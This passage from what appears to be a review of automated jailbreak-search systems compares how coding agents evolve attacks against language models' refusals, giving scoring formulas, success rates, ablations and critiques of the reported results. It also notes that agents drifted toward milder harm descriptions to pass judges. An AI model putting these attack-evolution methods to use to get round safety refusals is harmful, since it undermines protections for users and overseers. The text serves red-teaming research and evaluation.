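$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + t).$$

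Here $r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $d$ measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and $n$ is the share of prompts unlike those of the previous three cycles. The last two terms measure coverage, where $c$ is the share of harm categories with at least three successes and $t$ is the share of targets with at least one.

Suppose one version succeeds on 50% of attempts by repeating a single idea, with $d = 0.3$, $n = 0.2$, $c = 0.5$ and $t = 1$, and scores 0.50. A more varied version succeeds on only 45% of attempts, but has $d = 0.5$, $n = 0.9$, $c = 0.75$ and $t = 1$, and scores 0.585. The agent would keep the more varied version.

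#### Does it help to edit the code?

Gautam and colleagues ran the search three times against GPT-4.1, each time for 30 cycles and with the same nine starting techniques. In the first run, the agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. In the second, it could also rewrite the prompt templates and add new ones. In the third, it could change any of the code in the file.

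| What the agent could change | Best success rate in any cycle | Average success rate, cycles 18–30 | Average overall score, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Numbers | 55% | 46% | 0.56 |
| Numbers and templates | 83% | 64% | 0.62 |
| Any code | 85% | 79% | 0.72 |

These rates are shares of attempts, not of behaviours. Gautam and colleagues conclude that each extra freedom lets the agent find attacks it couldn't otherwise express. The evidence for templates is strong, since they raised the best rate by 28 percentage points. Unrestricted code added only two more, which could easily be chance with one run per condition. Its clearer benefit was keeping the success rate high from cycle to cycle.

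The scoring formula may explain part of that benefit. A new template earned novelty credit for only a cycle or two, so the agent with templates had to keep replacing ones that still worked. The agent with full access could write code that generated more varied prompts. An evaluator who needs one strong attack might therefore gain less from code than one who needs a steady supply of different attacks.

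Some of the gain from editing text may also come from making milder requests. In the second and third runs, the agent could reword the descriptions of the harm categories, and AutoRISE's general instructions note that milder descriptions can raise success. TAP's relevance check is meant to prevent the same drift. The judges still require a harmful response, which limits the problem, but a response can be harmful without matching the original category description.

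Gautam and colleagues also ran two full searches, which cost $116 in total, and collected the 200 best prompts from each. One search attacked four moderately defended models. Its prompts had an average success rate of 40% on five other models, compared with 23% for the best existing collection. Two small models accounted for most of that average, and the rate on GPT-5.2 was 3%. The other search was longer and attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Its prompts succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-5.4, 27% on o4-mini and 8.5% on GPT-5.2.

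### AgenticRed, RedDarwin and REPRO

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves complete attack systems, including the loop that determines what to try after a refusal. The search starts with an archive containing a general method for improving an answer through self-criticism and a version of Sabbaghi and colleagues' Adversarial Reasoning that uses the judge's confidence instead of the target's probabilities. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and programs three new systems. The search tests each on 16 behaviours, then tests the best on 50 and adds it to the archive.

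*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with far more material, converting 47 published attacks into programs with a common format, called skills. A coding agent then revises one skill, combines two, or writes a new one without assigned parents. When choosing skills to combine, the search favours those whose earlier offspring did well, even if the skills themselves were not very successful. A weak attack can still contain a useful component. Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%.

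*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) still evolves prompts, but uses a library of strategies to guide the changes. The program sorts refusals into six types and looks up strategies suited to each. If the library has none, a language model writes one, and later runs can reuse it. The library began with 37 hand-written strategies and has grown to 58.

The table shows each program's results on some of the newer models its developers tested.

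| Program | Starting material | What evolves | Success on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | Two attack systems | Code for a complete system | GPT-5.1 100%, GPT-5.2 88%, Claude Haiku 4.5 48% |
| RedDarwin | 47 published attacks | Code for individual attacks | GPT-5.6-Sol 100%, Claude Sonnet 5 92%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 80% |
| REPRO | One attack, 37 strategies and a set of example jailbreaks | Prompts and the strategy library | 100% on all 36 targets, including GPT-5-nano and Grok-4.1 |

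RedDarwin has the most impressive results, because its targets are the newest, the agent had only ten queries per request, and only responses with the judge's top score counted as successes. GPT-5.6-Sol may have been an easier target than it appears, since the search had used another GPT-5.6 model during development.

The attack AgenticRed developed on Llama-2-7B also worked on the much newer commercial models in the table, which its search never queried. But it needed many queries, averaging 94 per success on GPT-5.1 and 736 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The answers may also have been less useful than the success rates imply. On Llama-2-7B, the system succeeded on 96% of behaviours by HarmBench's classifier but averaged only 0.58 out of 1 on StrongREJECT.

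Yuan and colleagues list much lower success rates for AutoDAN-Turbo, including 15.5% on GPT-5.1 and 1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took these figures from another study. On DeepSeek-R1, that study reports 0.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo but 82.5% for PAIR. That gap suggests a problem with the study's version of AutoDAN-Turbo, so its figures are weak evidence that strategy libraries have stopped working.

REPRO's 100% success rate is the least informative result, because the search stops when its judge, an eight-billion-parameter model, accepts a response, and that same verdict counts as a success. As Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge, the figure shows only that the search eventually produced responses that this judge accepted. The median attack used 24 queries, the size of the first batch of prompts, so for at least half of the behaviours in that measurement, the search succeeded with 24 variants of the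 starting attack, before any evolution.

### What happens without the starting library?

These programs need less hand-written text for each target than earlier methods. Liu and colleagues claim that their program discovers strategies from scratch, and Alotaibi and Ahmed write that REPRO works without manually crafted templates. But REPRO's 37 strategies are hand-written, as are the 15 structural templates it uses when a search stalls. Removing the starting material and running the search again would better test how much a program depends on it.

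With two attack systems in its archive, AgenticRed reached a 96% success rate within six generations. Yuan and colleagues also ran the search without the stronger system, which had succeeded on about half of the behaviours against Llama-2-7B. The remaining system had succeeded on 4%. GPT-5, which designed the new systems, still had the same tools and could have rebuilt the missing one. It worked out a similar mechanism by the second generation, but the search then stopped improving. GPT-5's first designs from the reduced archive relied heavily on mutating prompts, whereas the designs that grew out of the full archive used scores to guide the search.

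*Claudini* (2026) tested the same thing with gradient-based attacks, which need the target's weights. Coding agents wrote new algorithms for finding suffixes like GCG's. Some agents started with 33 existing methods and their results, while others started with GCG alone. The table gives the lowest loss each agent reached (lower is better).

| Agent | Started with GCG alone | Started with all 33 methods |
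|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Both agents did much worse when they started from GCG alone instead of the library. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings and never matched the best existing method, which had a loss of 3.78 without tuning. Opus did beat that method, but both agents had internet access, and Opus used it to find and apply another published attack. Its result therefore doesn't show what an agent could do with no earlier methods except GCG.

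Ma and colleagues instead removed skills after the evolution had finished, then let coding agents attack Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 requests, with ten queries each. The Kimi agent succeeded on 25% of requests with no skills, 50% with the 47 original skills, and 75% with the evolved skills as well. A second agent, built on Grok, went from 30% without skills to 50% with all of them. Each request accounts for five percentage points, but the results suggest that the library helps a great deal and that an agent can succeed on some requests without it. The experiment didn't test what RedDarwin would have evolved from a smaller set of attacks.

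*Genesis* (2025) attacks agents that browse the web. Removing its strategy library reduced performance more than removing any other component. That test also removed the module that builds the library, so it shows the value of learning from past attempts, not of human-written starting material.

AutoDAN-Turbo remains the best evidence that a search can start with an empty library, since adding human strategies at the beginning hardly changed its results. This may be because its search procedure was designed by hand and the program only had to write short descriptions of tactics, which a language model can produce from general knowledge. AgenticRed and *Claudini* had the agent design the procedure itself, and good examples of procedures may be harder to replace.

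The model that designs the attacks also contributes its own knowledge, which ablating the library doesn't remove. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, the search barely improved on its archive. They found that DeepSeek-R1's designs made little use of ideas from earlier research, while GPT-5's drew on them freely.

### Do the programs find anything new?

A strategy can be missing from the starting library and still be familiar to researchers. In AutoRISE's search against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the nine starting techniques succeeded on only 1–2% of attempts, so the agent tried others, and two of these produced 97% of the successes. Both resemble earlier methods, though Gautam and colleagues call them inventions. One is a cipher attack like bijection learning, which dates from 2024. The other uses a long series of example answers, as does many-shot jailbreaking, the subject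 of a paper that Liu and colleagues cited in 2024. The agent's instructions also included a list of techniques and hints for attacking frontier models. The search was useful for finding which methods suited which target, but it probably didn't invent them.

The agent's other discoveries derive more clearly from the starting techniques. In the test with unrestricted code, it wrote eight new prompt generators, each of which combined at least two of the starting techniques. In the search against weaker models, three of the original nine techniques produced 90% of the successes.

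Yuan and colleagues describe AgenticRed's strategies as emergent, but they also report that its designs kept reusing the same published ideas. In ten generations against Llama-2-7B, all ten designs used attack templates and genetic operators, and eight used a known way of discouraging refusals. *Claudini* similarly found that its agents mostly combined and tuned existing methods. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. These combinations still beat every earlier method in the comparison.

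RedDarwin's skills without assigned parents come closest to testing whether new strategies are as good as revised ones. The table gives average success rates for the skills of each kind that did best during development. The second column covers new requests and three models that weren't attacked during the search.

| Kind of skill | During development | New requests and models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original attacks (best five) | 50% | 38% |
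| Revised (best five) | 85% | 66% |
| Combined (best three) | 98% | 72% |
| New, without assigned parents (best three) | 97% | 55% |

The new skills did better than the original attacks but lost much more of their success than the revised or combined ones when the requests and models changed. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the three new skills succeeded on 12%, 26% and 32% of requests, while LASH, one of the original attacks, succeeded on 80%. The pattern is tentative because there were only three new skills. Published attacks may contain ideas that work on many models, whereas a new skill has been shown to work only on the four models used to develop it. The new skills were also not independent of the library, because the agent could read the existing skills and their results while writing new ones.

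*JailbreakSkill* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a library can improve beyond its starting point. After an initial round of attacks, the program analyses the failures in each category of harm and writes new skills to address them. These skills succeeded on many behaviours where the initial library had failed. However, the reported gains compare success within 10 attempts before the new skills were added with success within 30 attempts afterwards, so the original library might also have succeeded on some of those behaviours with 20 more attempts.
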